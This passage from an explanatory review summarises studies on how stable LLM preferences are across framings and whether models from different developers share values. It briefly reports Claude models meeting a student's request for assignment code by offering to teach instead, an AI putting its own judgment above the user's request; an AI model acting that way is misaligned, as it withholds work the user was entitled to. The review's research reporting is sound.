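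### How stable are these preferences?

Models usually make choices in the middle of some other task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects those choices. They asked five models to choose between countries, for example by saying which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. They asked either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

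They compared every pair of these settings for each model and question, 300 comparisons in all, and found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of them. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest model was the least. Compared with their average rankings, all five models ranked poorer countries higher in video scripts and richer countries higher when the question stood alone.

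Trhlik and colleagues also tested 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten lives to one into four to one or twenty-five to one. So we can be fairly confident that a model values one kind of outcome above another, but an exact rate from a single setting is unreliable.

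The wording can matter even more. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose a given option 4.3 per cent of the time in one version and 68.8 per cent of the time in the other.

Models' preferences about time are also shaky. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later followed a smooth curve like the one psychologists see in people, but they excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on 960 prompts each and found their behaviour unstable.

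People's preferences change with wording too, so a model whose preferences do this can still have priorities. But an agent whose final goal changes with the kind of document it's writing isn't much like Bostrom's sand-counter, which pursues one goal everywhere.

### Are models from different developers becoming more alike?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies built them. They suggest that the models learned similar values because their training texts overlap. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found even closer agreement when it gave ten models 3,000 realistic dilemmas and scored their choices on ten broad values, such as security and conformity. The correlation between any two models' scores was at least 0.99.

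In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found much more disagreement. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to favour one reasonable value over another. In one, a user asks for a short, punchy statement with no caveats, telling a board meeting that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. They gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, using a scale that Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote for each request. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

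The models' priorities often differed by developer. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini emotional depth. When a student asked for a short piece of code for an assignment due the next day, three Claude models offered to teach the student how to write it instead. For other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company could differ as much as models from different companies. The sample included only one model from Google and one from xAI, so it is weak evidence about those companies' other models.

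These results can all be true, because models can agree on average and disagree about particular cases. Suppose one model puts safety ahead of freedom in dilemmas 1 to 50 and freedom ahead of safety in dilemmas 51 to 100, while another does the reverse. They will have identical overall scores for both values but disagree about every dilemma. Zhang and colleagues also designed their requests to be difficult, and studied the developers' differences using the cases that caused the most disagreement. Everyday requests would probably cause less disagreement.

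What models say about their values can also differ from what they do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values models endorsed on a questionnaire poorly predicted their choices in the dilemmas, and the same was true of the 47 human participants. Gemini stood out on the questionnaire, where its average correlation with the other models was only 0.70, but not in the dilemmas. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes a way to measure such gaps but tested it on only three models. It had to leave Claude out of the main comparison because Claude gave mostly neutral answers when asked for its general principles.

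The most recent of these studies, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), found that the most capable models from different companies share a closely matched core of values, while the values of weaker models vary more. It attributes this variation to limited ability and less thorough training, not to a real diversity of values. But successive versions of the same model had different values, so a company's next model may not share the priorities of its current one.

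Capable models from different developers have generally converged on broad values, but they still make different trade-offs when those values conflict. The studies used different questions and mostly compared models by ability, so they don't show whether the remaining differences are shrinking over time.

This agreement is also weak evidence that general intelligences would have to share our priorities, or one another's. The companies train their models on much of the same text and want to sell helpful assistants, so we would expect the models to have similar values. Mazeika and colleagues showed that developers can also change these values by training a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's political bias decreased, even in situations that weren't part of the training. If developers can do this without making a model much less capable, the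 present agreement mostly results from what they chose to build.
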